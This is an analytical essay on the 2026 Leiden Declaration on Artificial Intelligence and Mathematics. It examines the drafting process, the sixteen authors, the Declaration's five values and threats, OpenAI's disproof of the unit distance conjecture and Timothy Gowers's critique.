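Gizmodo quoted that editorial on the day the Declaration came out, so Sorger had probably seen these reactions before publication. According to another item in the same newsletter, the IMU was preparing the issue during the Abel Prize week, 25 to 29 May. Some people outside the working group had evidently read the text by then, and not all of them seem to have liked everything in it.

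Others must have seen the text early too. In Leiden University's announcement, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, praised the Declaration, and Leslie Ann Goldberg, the head of computer science at Oxford, warned about inaccurate AI drafts. Gizmodo reported that more than 130 people had signed by the time of publication. But these early readers may have seen a nearly finished text so that they could support it, rather than a draft they could still change. Neither Scholze's nor Goldberg's published remarks mention suggesting any changes.

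Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not one of the Declaration's authors, wrote in support of it that it was "the result of months of community input" about the values and goals of mathematicians. He called the exercise extremely valuable and thought mathematicians should have been discussing these questions systematically years ago. He does not say whether he contributed comments himself. Still, his remark and Sorger's editorial are evidence from outside the group that a real consultation took place. Tao and the IMU both endorsed the result, so they are not neutral, but they would have had little reason to invent a consultation.

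It is unclear how much the consultation changed the text. None of the drafters gives an example of a sentence they added, removed or rewrote because of an outside comment. The changes they mention, such as the greater length and the decision to make recommendations, could have come entirely from discussions within the group.

The working group does not appear to have published any drafts that readers could compare. The public archive Zenodo holds the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* as a single file, marked version 1 and dated 2 June 2026. When governments or standards bodies hold a formal consultation, they often publish the draft, and sometimes the comments and their replies, so that others can see which objections they accepted. The working group members were volunteers and had no obligation to do this, but without published drafts, readers have to take the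 word "extensive" on trust.

The Declaration is still partly the living statement the organisers had in mind, because the working group continues to collect comments. On the Declaration's *News* page, the group thanks individuals and institutions for their feedback and invites more. In June 2026 Kra said the group would meet at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July to discuss next steps, but did not expect to revise the text for at least another year. Critics who first saw the Declaration in June could therefore at best influence a later version.

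### The tulip deadline and the OpenAI announcement

At one point the group hoped to finish before the tulips bloomed, as one co-author had suggested. Tulips usually bloom in the Netherlands between late March and early May, so the group missed this target by at least several weeks. Portegies told the Lorentz Center that the suggestion still helped the process, as did the tulip pictures some members used to sign off their emails. The tulip became the Declaration's logo. It also represents the country where the workshop took place, and for Portegies it came to symbolise the group's bottom-up way of making decisions.

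Because of the delay, the Declaration appeared on 2 June, about two weeks after OpenAI announced one of the best-known AI results of the year, its model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Many journalists connected the two events, and casual readers could easily conclude that the mathematicians were reacting to OpenAI. In the post on the press coverage, Harris objects that none of the authors knew about the announcement in advance and that they had been discussing the release date for more than a month before choosing 2 June.

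Harris is right that the announcement did not cause the Declaration, since the October notice appeared long before it. But the authors helped connect the two. In a comment for the launch, Ochigame cited the disproof as an example of results that raise "deep worries" about closed access, attribution and transparency. The group also says its text reflects AI technologies and mathematical practice as of May 2026, so the authors may still have been revising it when OpenAI published its result, though the Declaration doesn't mention that result.

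Harris also objected to the mood that journalists attributed to the authors. The journal *Science* had called the Declaration a "public cry for help", and a podcast host called it a very worried document. Harris rejected this as an insult to the authors' dignity and a way of neutralising what they had written, and said that at least some of them were motivated by outrage, disgust or indignation. Harris also cited Ochigame's answer to a *New York Times* journalist who had asked whether mathematicians might seem to be defending an outdated profession. Ochigame was not worried that technology would make mathematics obsolete, but did worry that a handful of corporations might destroy the institutions that allow the field to flourish.

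Kra also denied that the text was a cry for help. She and Portegies both called it a wake-up call, a milder description than Harris's. Harris believes that most of the authors agree that language models are a "fundamentally unethical technology", a phrase from the science-fiction author Ted Chiang. The Declaration says nothing so sweeping; it allows for the use of AI and says that some tools and developers will align with its provisions. Harris also told a reader that many of the authors are quite keen on AI, which is hard to reconcile with most of them sharing Chiang's view. Harris's account is therefore better evidence of Harris's own motives than of the group's.

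### Six months or eight

The accounts also differ on how long the drafting took. In the IMU newsletter, Sorger writes that the working group developed the text in the six months after the workshop. The working group says it took eight months, as do Kra and Harris. The workshop ended on 19 September 2025, eight and a half months before publication. Six months would have ended in March 2026, which does not fit well with Sorger's statement that the text reflects AI as of May.

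Sorger's sentence matches the one on the Declaration's website almost word for word, except for the number of months. The IMU may have used an earlier description of the project that the group wrote in the spring and later updated. Or a fairly complete draft may have existed by March, around the time of the tulip deadline, with the remaining months spent on feedback and final agreement. Either way, eight months is the better figure for the whole process.

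Several of the sources that give this account repeat the group's own wording, so their number means little. The Lorentz Center, for example, uses nearly the same sentence as the website. Kra and Harris are more useful witnesses because they attended the meetings, but they were speaking after the Declaration had attracted wide support. The same applies to the articles listed on the Declaration's news page that Mateja Jamnik wrote for *Communications of the ACM* in June and Portegies wrote for *Nature* in July.

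People who are pleased with a result tend to remember the arguments that led to it as productive, and they can get small details wrong. In the published interview, for instance, Kra calls the workshop "Mechanization of Mathematics", which was not quite its title. The drafters are easier to believe when they describe the process as difficult, because they had good reason to present the Declaration as the view of a united profession. Ochigame called the writing arduous, Kra spoke of clashes, and Portegies admitted that he had considered giving up on recommendations.

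## The sixteen authors and how representative they were

The sixteen authors are ten mathematicians, three computer scientists, a philosopher, a historian and an anthropologist. The Declaration lists them alphabetically, as is usual in mathematics, and gives their universities but not their fields or ranks. Most of the fields and ranks in the table come from university pages and the authors' own profiles. A dash under "Career stage" marks an unconfirmed rank, and a dash in the last column means no known role beyond authorship.

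| Author | University | Field | Career stage | Role in the workshop or drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarod Alper | Washington | Algebraic geometry | Professor | Confirmed participant by May 2025 |
| Michael Barany | Edinburgh | History of mathematics | Senior lecturer | Confirmed participant by May 2025 |
| Alain Chavarri Villarello | VU Amsterdam | Number theory, formalization | PhD candidate (May 2025) | – |
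| Sander Dahmen | VU Amsterdam | Number theory, formalization | Associate professor | – |
| Walter Dean | Warwick | Philosophy of mathematics, logic | Associate professor | Confirmed participant by May 2025 |
| Karthik Ganapathy | California, San Diego | Algebra | Postdoctoral fellow | Publicised the text |
| Michael Harris | Columbia | Number theory | Professor | Had the idea with Martin and Ochigame; coordinator |
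| David Holmes | Leiden | Pure mathematics | Professor | – |
| Mateja Jamnik | Cambridge | Artificial intelligence | Professor | Workshop organiser |
| Steven Kelk | Maastricht | Algorithms, discrete optimisation | – | – |
| Bryna Kra | Northwestern | Dynamical systems | Professor | Confirmed participant by May 2025 |
| Ursula Martin | Oxford | Computer science | Emeritus fellow | Had the idea with Harris and Ochigame |
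| Bartosz Naskręcki | Adam Mickiewicz; Warsaw University of Technology | Number theory | – | Runs the website with Schmitt |
| Rodrigo Ochigame | Leiden | Anthropology and history of science | Assistant professor | Workshop organiser; had the idea with Harris and Martin; coordinator |
| Jim Portegies | Eindhoven University of Technology | Applied analysis, AI | Assistant professor | Convener; confirmed participant by May 2025 |
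| Johannes Schmitt | ETH Zurich | Algebraic geometry | – | Runs the website with Naskręcki |

### Sixteen or seventeen

The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* mistakenly gives the working group 17 members. The Declaration names 16, and *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published* (2026), from Wadham College, Oxford, where Martin is an emeritus fellow, also gives 16. The error may come from the author list, which has 17 lines of affiliations because Naskręcki has two universities. The Next Web also wrote that the Declaration came out on a Monday, but 2 June 2026 was a Tuesday.

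The figure of fifteen universities is right if it includes both of Naskręcki's and counts VU Amsterdam and Leiden, which have two authors each, only once. The archive record for the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists only fourteen institutions. It leaves out Warsaw and lists the University of Zurich instead of ETH Zurich, which is a separate university. The Declaration's website lists Schmitt in ETH's mathematics department, so the archive record is probably wrong about Zurich.

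The Declaration is not a statement by fifteen universities, however. Its website says that neither Schmitt's and Naskręcki's addresses nor the signatories' affiliations imply institutional endorsement of the text.

### Who did what

Portegies convened the working group and handles questions from the press and from institutions that want to endorse the text. Schmitt and Naskręcki are the website's "current convenors and administrators", but the Declaration names only Portegies as convener of the working group. Running the website became important mainly after publication, when the signatures arrived. It presumably includes moderating the list and dealing with people who sign under someone else's name.

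Breman reported in December 2025 that Portegies, Ochigame and Harris coordinated the committee formed on the last day of the workshop, but Portegies remembers that, after the week was over, the others asked him to facilitate. Breman may have learned of the arrangement later and included it in her account of the final session. If she is right about the three names, two of the three people who had the idea in Cambridge also led the project at the start.

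Some authors helped to publicise the text. Martin told *The New York Times* that it aims to "frame the conversation about future directions". When the Declaration had about 1,500 signatures, Ganapathy, in *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, asked readers of a mathematics mailing list to sign it and share it with colleagues.

We know much less about who wrote what, who proposed each recommendation, or whose view prevailed in any dispute. Many biomedical journals require a statement of each author's contribution, but the Declaration has none and lists its authors alphabetically. The list does show who took responsibility for the text. This fits the working group's view of authorship, since they count it among the values of mathematics that specific people take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. Harris, Kra, Ochigame and Portegies have said the most in public about the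 drafting, but they did not necessarily write the most.

The group published only what all sixteen could accept, so the proportions in the table matter less than they would if the authors had voted. The one philosopher could hold up a sentence for as long as any of the ten mathematicians. It matters more which kinds of people were missing altogether, because nobody could object on their behalf with the same force.

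### Historians, philosophers and computer scientists

The three authors from the humanities and social sciences study questions that the Declaration addresses. Barany, in *Dr Michael Barany*, describes research on how people produce abstract knowledge and how that knowledge derives from their social and political circumstances. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center about studying how mathematicians assess a purported proof in practice and judge whether a result is original. Dean has doctorates in philosophy and computer science and also works on the history and philosophy of computation, according to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Walter Dean*.

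Jamnik, one of the computer scientists, has also served as specialist adviser to a House of Lords committee on AI, according to the University of Cambridge. That experience is relevant to the Declaration's recommendations for governments. Kra led the American Mathematical Society from 2023 to 2025 and so knew from experience how a professional society works.

The mathematicians are less varied. At least seven of the ten work in algebra, number theory or algebraic geometry, which matches Gowers's impression of the workshop. Only Portegies belongs to an applied mathematics group. Applied mathematicians often rely on simulations and numerical methods, and might have given proof a less central place among the values of mathematics. Pure mathematicians also disagree about proof, as the workshop had shown, but nearly all would agree that proofs are what they publish.

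### Authors who build or test the technology

At least seven of the sixteen work on AI or proof assistants. One of them, Dahmen, received a large Dutch research grant in February 2026 to make modern research on Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, checkable by computer. According to VU Amsterdam's *Vici grant awarded to Sander Dahmen* (2026), this is difficult because the research mixes abstract theory with heavy calculations that current proof assistants hardly support. Dahmen's team will let an outside program do a calculation and have the proof assistant verify only the result. This can save a lot of work. For example, it's hard to find the factors of a very large number, but easy to check them by multiplying them together.

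Chavarri Villarello works on a related project under Dahmen's supervision and won a Dutch prize for presenting it, according to VU Amsterdam's *KWG PhD Prize 2025 awarded to Alain Chavarri Villarello* (2025). Jamnik, in *Mateja Jamnik*, describes combining language models and other neural methods with symbolic reasoning for mathematical discovery. Portegies moved into AI from the mathematics of data analysis.

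Alper founded the University of Washington's Math AI Lab with Vasily Ilin. The lab is running 14 projects with 61 students in autumn 2026. In an article about an earlier Lean lab at the same university, Alper encouraged other mathematicians to "get involved and play an active role".

Schmitt and Naskręcki have helped test what AI can do. Schmitt led the development of IMProofBench, a benchmark in which mathematicians grade the proofs that language models write for research-level problems. Naskręcki contributed to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models.

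So the authors knew the technology much better than most mathematicians do. Some of them also have a professional interest in what the Declaration recommends. If journals insisted on formal verification more often, for instance, research like Dahmen's would become more valuable. Their interest does not make the recommendation wrong, but a group without formalization specialists might have given it less attention.

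Harris wrote on Silicon Reckoner that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied". Harris himself, a number theorist at Columbia, is one of the field's most outspoken critics of the AI industry, while Alper teaches students to use AI for mathematics.

### The AI companies

None of the sixteen authors lists an AI company as an affiliation. In May 2025, Commelin and colleagues named 23 confirmed participants. Two of them, Hubert and Jiang, were company employees, and neither became an author.

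By August 2026, Jarod Alper's homepage listed a position as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, on leave from the University of Washington. The page gives no starting date, so Alper may have taken the position after the group finished the text.

Having no company employees made it easier for the group to criticise the industry, and for readers to believe that it spoke for mathematicians. But the Declaration also makes claims about why companies train their models on mathematics and how they decide when to announce results. An employee could have told the group where these claims were inaccurate or too general, though their employer might not have let them sign the final text. Industry researchers may still have commented on the early draft.

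### From the workshop to the author list

Five of the 23 confirmed participants became authors: Alper, Barany, Dean, Kra and Portegies. Two more authors, Jamnik and Ochigame, were organisers. The other nine were in neither group, though two of them, Harris and Martin, had a part in the workshop programme. Some of the remaining seven probably came through the open call for applications.

If all 23 people on the May list attended, about 32 of the roughly sixty people at the workshop were neither organisers nor on the list. Nine of these 32 became authors, a slightly higher share than the five out of 23 from the list. The people the organisers had advertised therefore did not dominate the writing. But authors had to be willing to spend eight months on the text, so they were probably more concerned about AI's effects than the average participant.

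Commelin, Taelman and Venkatesh organised the workshop but are not authors. No published account explains why. All three had signed the organisers' article, which called for a statement of ethical principles, so they are unlikely to have opposed the idea.

We also can't assume that other participants stayed off the list because they disagreed. Avigad, Buzzard and Dijkgraaf were among the 23 and publicly supported the finished text, while Gowers chose not to sign. Most people who attend a workshop don't have time to take on another long project.

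### Senior and junior authors

The Declaration says that AI's threats to mathematics often affect students and early-career mathematicians disproportionately. Portegies told the Lorentz Center that someone just starting out could lose confidence, and might even leave research, if AI suddenly solved the problems they were working on.

Few of the authors were in that position. Five are full professors, including Leiden University's *David Holmes*, and Martin is an emeritus fellow. Only Chavarri Villarello and Ganapathy are clearly early in their careers. Chavarri Villarello was still a PhD candidate in May 2025, and Ganapathy completed a doctorate in August 2024, according to UC San Diego's *Karthik Ganapathy*. Ochigame and Portegies are assistant professors, a junior rank but usually much more secure than a temporary fellowship.

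Two people are not many, but they could block a passage like everyone else. Doing so may have been harder for them. Chavarri Villarello was working with a supervisor in the same group, and young researchers depend on senior ones for references and jobs. There is no evidence that this kept either of them quiet. Kra told the Rényi Institute that her own students were enthusiastic and almost touched that someone had considered their future, but this is her account, and her students may not have wanted to criticise her work.

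### Five countries

Six authors work in the Netherlands, four in the United States, four in the United Kingdom, and one each in Poland and Switzerland. The Dutch contingent is large because the workshop was in Leiden and three of the organisers worked in the Netherlands. No author lists an institution outside Europe and North America, although the session that formed the drafting committee had recommended including the Global South.

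The workshop was already this narrow. All 23 confirmed participants worked in Europe or North America. They and the authors worked in nine countries: the five above plus France, Sweden, Italy and Canada. The workshop had participants from ten countries. If all 23 came, and if the organisers counted people by where they worked, at most one of those ten can have been on another continent. The committee could hardly have recruited a geographically diverse group of authors from the people there.

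An affiliation shows only where someone works now. Ganapathy earned a first degree in Chennai, and Alper has held posts in Bogotá and Canberra. Barany's main current project is about the globalization of modern mathematics. But these authors now work at universities that are wealthy by international standards. The Declaration warns that researchers without access to AI tools will be at a disadvantage, and a mathematician at a university that can't afford the subscriptions might have had more to say on this, or wanted different remedies.

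The consultation may have made up for some of this. The IMU, which followed the drafting, represents mathematicians around the world. But without the commenters' names, nobody outside the group can tell how many of them worked elsewhere. The signatories are more international than the authors. By mid-June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* listed people at universities in Mexico, Ecuador and Japan, and Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* later included a mathematician at North-West University in South Africa. Their support suggests the text appealed to mathematicians far from where its authors work, although signing gave them no say in the wording.

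## The text's argument: five values and five threats

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* begins with five values that the working group believes mathematicians have a joint interest in preserving. It then describes five ways AI threatens these values. It adds that AI contributes to harms outside mathematics, such as mass surveillance, and that mathematicians who do nothing may become complicit. It concludes that there is "an urgent need for a considered response" from the mathematical community.

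| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces plausible but unreliable proofs, and reviewers cannot keep up |
| Specific authors take credit for results and answer for their correctness | Models reuse published work without properly citing it |
| Anyone can in principle verify an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Institutions reward AI use for its own sake, which disadvantages people without access |
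| Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before experts can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians direct their own research and gain understanding from it | Companies' involvement shifts research towards what AI can do, and understanding may disappear |

The working group writes that AI threatens "each of these values", but the five threats don't quite match the five values. The group discusses the danger to independent verification, the third value, under unreliable proofs, while the third threat is about jobs, funding and access. In the press release, which Harris posted on Silicon Reckoner, the third threat is that mathematicians will depend on proprietary AI and expensive computing to produce competitive results. This is closer to the third value, although being unable to produce competitive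 results is different from being unable to check results.

### How each threat works

Unreliable proofs are a problem because generating a proof takes much less time than checking it. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) cite the mathematician Daniel Litt's point that institutions have long relied on mathematical text as a sign that its author has some expertise. Polished text is now a less reliable sign, because language models produce it whether or not the argument works. Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford, whom Tangermann quotes in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*, says this matters so much in mathematics because new research almost always builds on older results, so researchers need to know that those results are correct.

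The threat extends to formalized proofs, because a proof assistant cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is at least 3. Stating this in Lean for all "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

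People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A formal statement that is accidentally easier than the intended one is worse, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Something similar happened in November 2025 with problem 124 on a website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, Nguyễn (2025) reported that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved it in Lean "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard replied that before everyone went crazy, someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the statement was correct.

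Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Aristotle had solved a weaker, much easier variant of the problem Erdős intended. Lean could not have detected this. Even without computers, deciding what a problem is can take judgement. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously.

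The second threat is to attribution. A language model can combine ideas from many of the papers it learned from without recording where each came from, so a reader may not be able to tell a new idea from an old one in different words. The earlier authors lose credit, which affects careers, and the reader can't trace the idea back to papers that might explain it better. The working group also objects that developers got training data by exploiting licences and access arrangements made without AI in mind, or by simply violating copyright.

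The third threat works through hiring and funding. If AI helps some researchers publish more, committees may come to expect that output from everyone. People who can't afford the best models, or who refuse to use a company's products because they object to its values, will then fall behind. Problems that suit AI may also gain prestige, as the workshop's organisers had warned.

Press releases and blog posts often lack the information that experts need to evaluate a result. A company may want publicity on a given date, but peer review can take months, so the public may already have the company's version by the time mathematicians have worked out how much of the result is new. The working group thinks that such reports tend to exaggerate the role of AI and undervalue the human work that made it possible. It also objects to companies using success at specific mathematical tasks to measure the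 general reasoning ability of their products.

Mathematicians could gradually lose their autonomy even if no one orders them to change subject. Scientific American explains that mathematicians choose questions for the techniques and ideas they may produce, while companies may prefer questions that show off their models. Because university budgets are under pressure, researchers may collaborate on a company's terms. The working group fears that some understanding of mathematics could be permanently lost as a result. Peter Scholze gave a similar reason for supporting the Declaration. He believes that the goal of research is human understanding and that ideas need years to grow, so he avoids using AI when he thinks about mathematics.

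### From proofs to warfare

The working group then turns to warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. The connection with pure mathematics is not obvious, and the group explains it only later, in the part of the text on commercial AI. Companies can use formal proofs to train general-purpose models, much as Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, hoping to improve the models' reasoning about other subjects. Some of these models are then used in applications that the working group finds deeply troubling. Mathematicians who write formal proofs for a public library may therefore help to build such systems without intending to.

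How much mathematicians contribute to military AI depends on whether skill at proving theorems carries over to other kinds of reasoning. The working group calls this an assumption but does not say whether it agrees. If the assumption is false, mathematicians probably contribute little. If it is true, companies have some reason to present mathematical results as evidence of general ability, a practice the working group calls misleading. Both complaints can be right, because skills may carry over in part and a company may still exaggerate, but the text would be stronger if the working group had said how far it thinks they carry over.

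The step from values to action also needs an extra premise. Even if mathematicians have long held a value, it doesn't follow that they should defend it against a technology that changes the conditions in which it made sense. The working group gives some reasons, for example that attribution supports the merit-based standards to which mathematicians aspire. But it mostly assumes that the five values are worth preserving, and Timothy Gowers has the most doubts about this assumption.

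### A surprising arrangement of points

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Ochigame's example at the launch, is a good test of these threats. The conjecture is about a simple question Erdős asked in 1946: among *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Placing *n* points in a row, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs at distance one. A square grid gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours at that distance. Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Most points in a large grid have twelve other points at distance five, four along the rows and columns and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, these distances all become one, and there are about 6*n* pairs. Some other distances give even more pairs, because their squares are sums of two squares in more ways.

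By choosing the distance well, Erdős got slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of *n*. The number of pairs was *n* to a power a little above 1, and the excess over 1 shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, and most experts agreed. The best known upper limit, from 1984, is roughly *n* to the power 4/3, well above his result.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had found arrangements for which the excess does not shrink. For infinitely many values of *n*, these arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that it could be 0.014. Though small, a fixed excess is always larger than one that shrinks to zero once the arrangement is large enough.

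The mathematics is easiest to follow in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) that simplifies the proof and comments on it. We can write the points of Erdős's grid as numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with larger number systems, in which each number has *d* coordinates and each coordinate is a point in the plane. Some of these numbers have size one in every coordinate, so adding one of them to another number moves every coordinate by one unit. Keeping only one coordinate of each number then gives an ordinary set of points in the plane with many unit distances.

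The model then let *d* grow. Suppose a system gives at most *A*ᵈ points, and each point has on average at least *B*ᵈ partners at distance one, with *B* greater than 1. Both bounds grow exponentially with *d*, so the average number of partners is at least a fixed power of the number of points. The hard part is keeping *A* and *B* fixed as *d* grows. For this the model used sequences of number systems whose existence follows from work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s. In the companion paper's simplest version, the excess in the exponent is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive excess disproves the conjecture.

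Sawin explains there why specialists could miss this. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's numbers with one other system and then enlarge the grid. This gives essentially the same bound for every system, so nothing suggests that a whole sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another co-author, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic". Most people had not tried to disprove the conjecture.

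### What the result says about the threats

The case best supports the drafters on attribution. Alon and colleagues write that the argument relies crucially on ideas from earlier papers, including one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, the workshop organiser. Melanie Matchett Wood, a co-author, objected that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite this related work. If a human had omitted the references, she wrote, mathematicians would assume that the author did not know the earlier papers and had reached the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of those papers.

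The model had probably used work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Victor Wang asked whether they expected an AI to turn that work into headline results with "potentially significant" financial consequences, and whether mathematicians who post their papers freely online want AI to have them too. The companion paper added the missing citations, but only because nine experts put in the effort, and few of the many AI results now appearing will get this much attention.

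Ochigame's complaint about closed access was also justified at the time. OpenAI had used an internal model and published only an abridged version of its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI did report how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing, which partly answers the complaint about transparency. Outsiders also caught up within a few months. *Stellar Colosseum (2026)* describes a system that coordinates many AI agents. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access, the system arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution to the same problem in a 22-page draft. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers who ran it already knew that an AI could solve the problem.

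The case is less clear as an example of bad publicity. OpenAI announced the result on its own website before any journal had reviewed it, and claimed that such reasoning would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is very close to what the working group objects to. But OpenAI published the proof and the companion paper on the same day, after outside mathematicians had checked the argument. Two OpenAI researchers had asked Litt to check it, and he was soon convinced. Gowers wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

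The companion paper also gave readers a more balanced picture than a company announcement usually does. Wood thought the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to spend as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to do that. She added that a single success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

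The proof was correct, so the result does not illustrate the threat of unreliable proofs, but it does show that checking depends on a proof's length. Wang noted that the simplified argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

There is also little sign that OpenAI distorted mathematicians' priorities. Bloom had listed the problem among the top ten Erdős problems in April 2026, a month before the announcement, so mathematicians already considered it important. Others quickly built on the solution. A discussion of the best possible exponent began on the website MathOverflow the day after the announcement, according to *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates (2026)*, which also contributed to the search for better explicit bounds. Still, Litt pointed out that AI has done its best independent work by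 going through whole lists of problems, while people choose a few and try to understand them deeply. If most results come from going through lists, areas of mathematics without a convenient list of problems may get less attention.

### Ten problems that were already solved

An earlier claim by OpenAI fits the working group's complaint about publicity much better. In October 2025, a month after the workshop, Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. "Open" on Bloom's website meant only that he did not know of a solution.

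Weil deleted the post. His colleague Mark Sellke had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open", but Weil's version made headlines. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. That criticism is a little unfair, since finding a forgotten paper is useful and Bloom needed the references. In November, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a paper led by OpenAI, listed the work under "deep literature search", which is a fair description.

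The mathematics was correct, as it was with the unit distance conjecture, but OpenAI presented the two results differently. In October a company executive announced a discovery on social media, and the people who had solved the problems went uncredited. In May the company consulted experts first, including Bloom, and published their comments alongside the proof. Sellke was one of the two researchers who asked Litt to check the proof. The working group was already drafting during the October dispute, although none of its members says the dispute influenced the text.

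### Gowers's doubts

Gowers wrote about the Declaration on his blog on 26 July 2026. He agreed that mathematicians widely hold the five values, but thought it more important to ask which of them they should fight for in future. He had no doubts about independent verification or rigorous proof, and he expected rigorous proof to matter even more in an age of AI.

Gowers's doubts about attribution come from a thought experiment. He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds and formalizes the solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. He also imagines that a language model can explain each solution well, in as much detail as anyone wants. Humans would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers asks whether mathematicians should resist such a future, and why.

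One reason is that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics. Gowers would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, but he does not think this justifies doing mathematics the slow way for the pleasure of a tiny fraction of the world's population. He compares theorems without owners to stars, most of which have no name. If one person gets a language model to solve an important problem and another digests the solution and explains it to other mathematicians, he would give most of the credit to the second person.

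The working group defends attribution partly because it makes someone responsible for correctness. Formalization could take over much of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, as with problem 124. If Gowers is right about where AI is going, the group's argument about credit is weaker in the long run. In the short run the two sides mostly agree, because Gowers considers missing attribution a problem now and wants people to credit the ideas that AI may have used. Young mathematicians who need a job in the next few years can't wait for a new system of credit to develop.

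Some readers think this future has already arrived. In August, after OpenAI published ten major results at once, a reader of Silicon Reckoner wrote that any requirement of human authorship seemed "rather obsolete already". Gowers also had trouble understanding what the working group meant by affirming such a requirement.

Gowers also finds the idea of "proper evaluation" problematic. Two mathematicians can judge the significance of the same result very differently without either being clearly wrong. Journals, hiring committees and prize juries nevertheless rely on such judgements, and the system rewards a few people generously, including Gowers himself, while it may neglect others whose less visible work is essential. This is a good objection to the value as the working group states it, but it is less effective against the corresponding threat, because someone can want a company to publish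 a proof without believing that experts would agree about the result's significance.

He considers that threat less serious than some of the others because when companies exaggerate, plenty of people publicly point it out. The October dispute supports his view, since Weil's post was gone within days. But that claim was easy to correct because Bloom ran the website and knew exactly what "open" meant there. When a company releases hundreds of results in areas with few specialists, there may be nobody as well placed to correct its claims.

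On autonomy, Gowers thinks mathematicians have a lot of power. He says a company could not use its money to interest them in research they found uninteresting. More often, he says, mathematicians point out what a system can't do, and companies feel challenged to do it. The working group worries instead that mathematicians may work on problems they find dull because that is where the grants and jobs are. Gowers does agree that researchers without access to good language models will be at a disadvantage, and calls this something to worry about.

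### The loss of mathematical culture

Gowers's greatest fear is that the expertise now in mathematicians' heads will disappear. He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills all mathematicians and nobody else. The literature would survive, but nobody would know what to do with it, and reviving the tradition would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if people no longer felt motivated to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, there might be far more mathematics on paper but no community that understood it.

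The working group has the same fear, and the two accounts agree most closely on this point. The group writes that expert knowledge is essential both for using mathematics and for asking new questions. In a column for Columbia, Harris similarly calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. But the working group mentions the loss of understanding in a passage mainly about technology companies, whereas Gowers traces it to people's motivation. This difference affects what mathematicians should do, because independent research laboratories and fairer contracts might protect them from companies but would not give a student a reason to spend five years learning to do what a machine already does well.

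Gowers believes that saving this culture will require mathematicians to care less about some things they now value, including the ownership of results. He suggests that future researchers might select from a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write books that help others enjoy it. But he doubts this, because a later version of ChatGPT might write the ideal textbook for each reader. People would still learn mathematics, but it would no longer be a collective endeavour.

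His mixed feelings come partly from experience. When he first heard about the unit distance result in a video call, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, while a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. By July, he had twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve a problem he had thought hard about.

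### After the autumn of 2026

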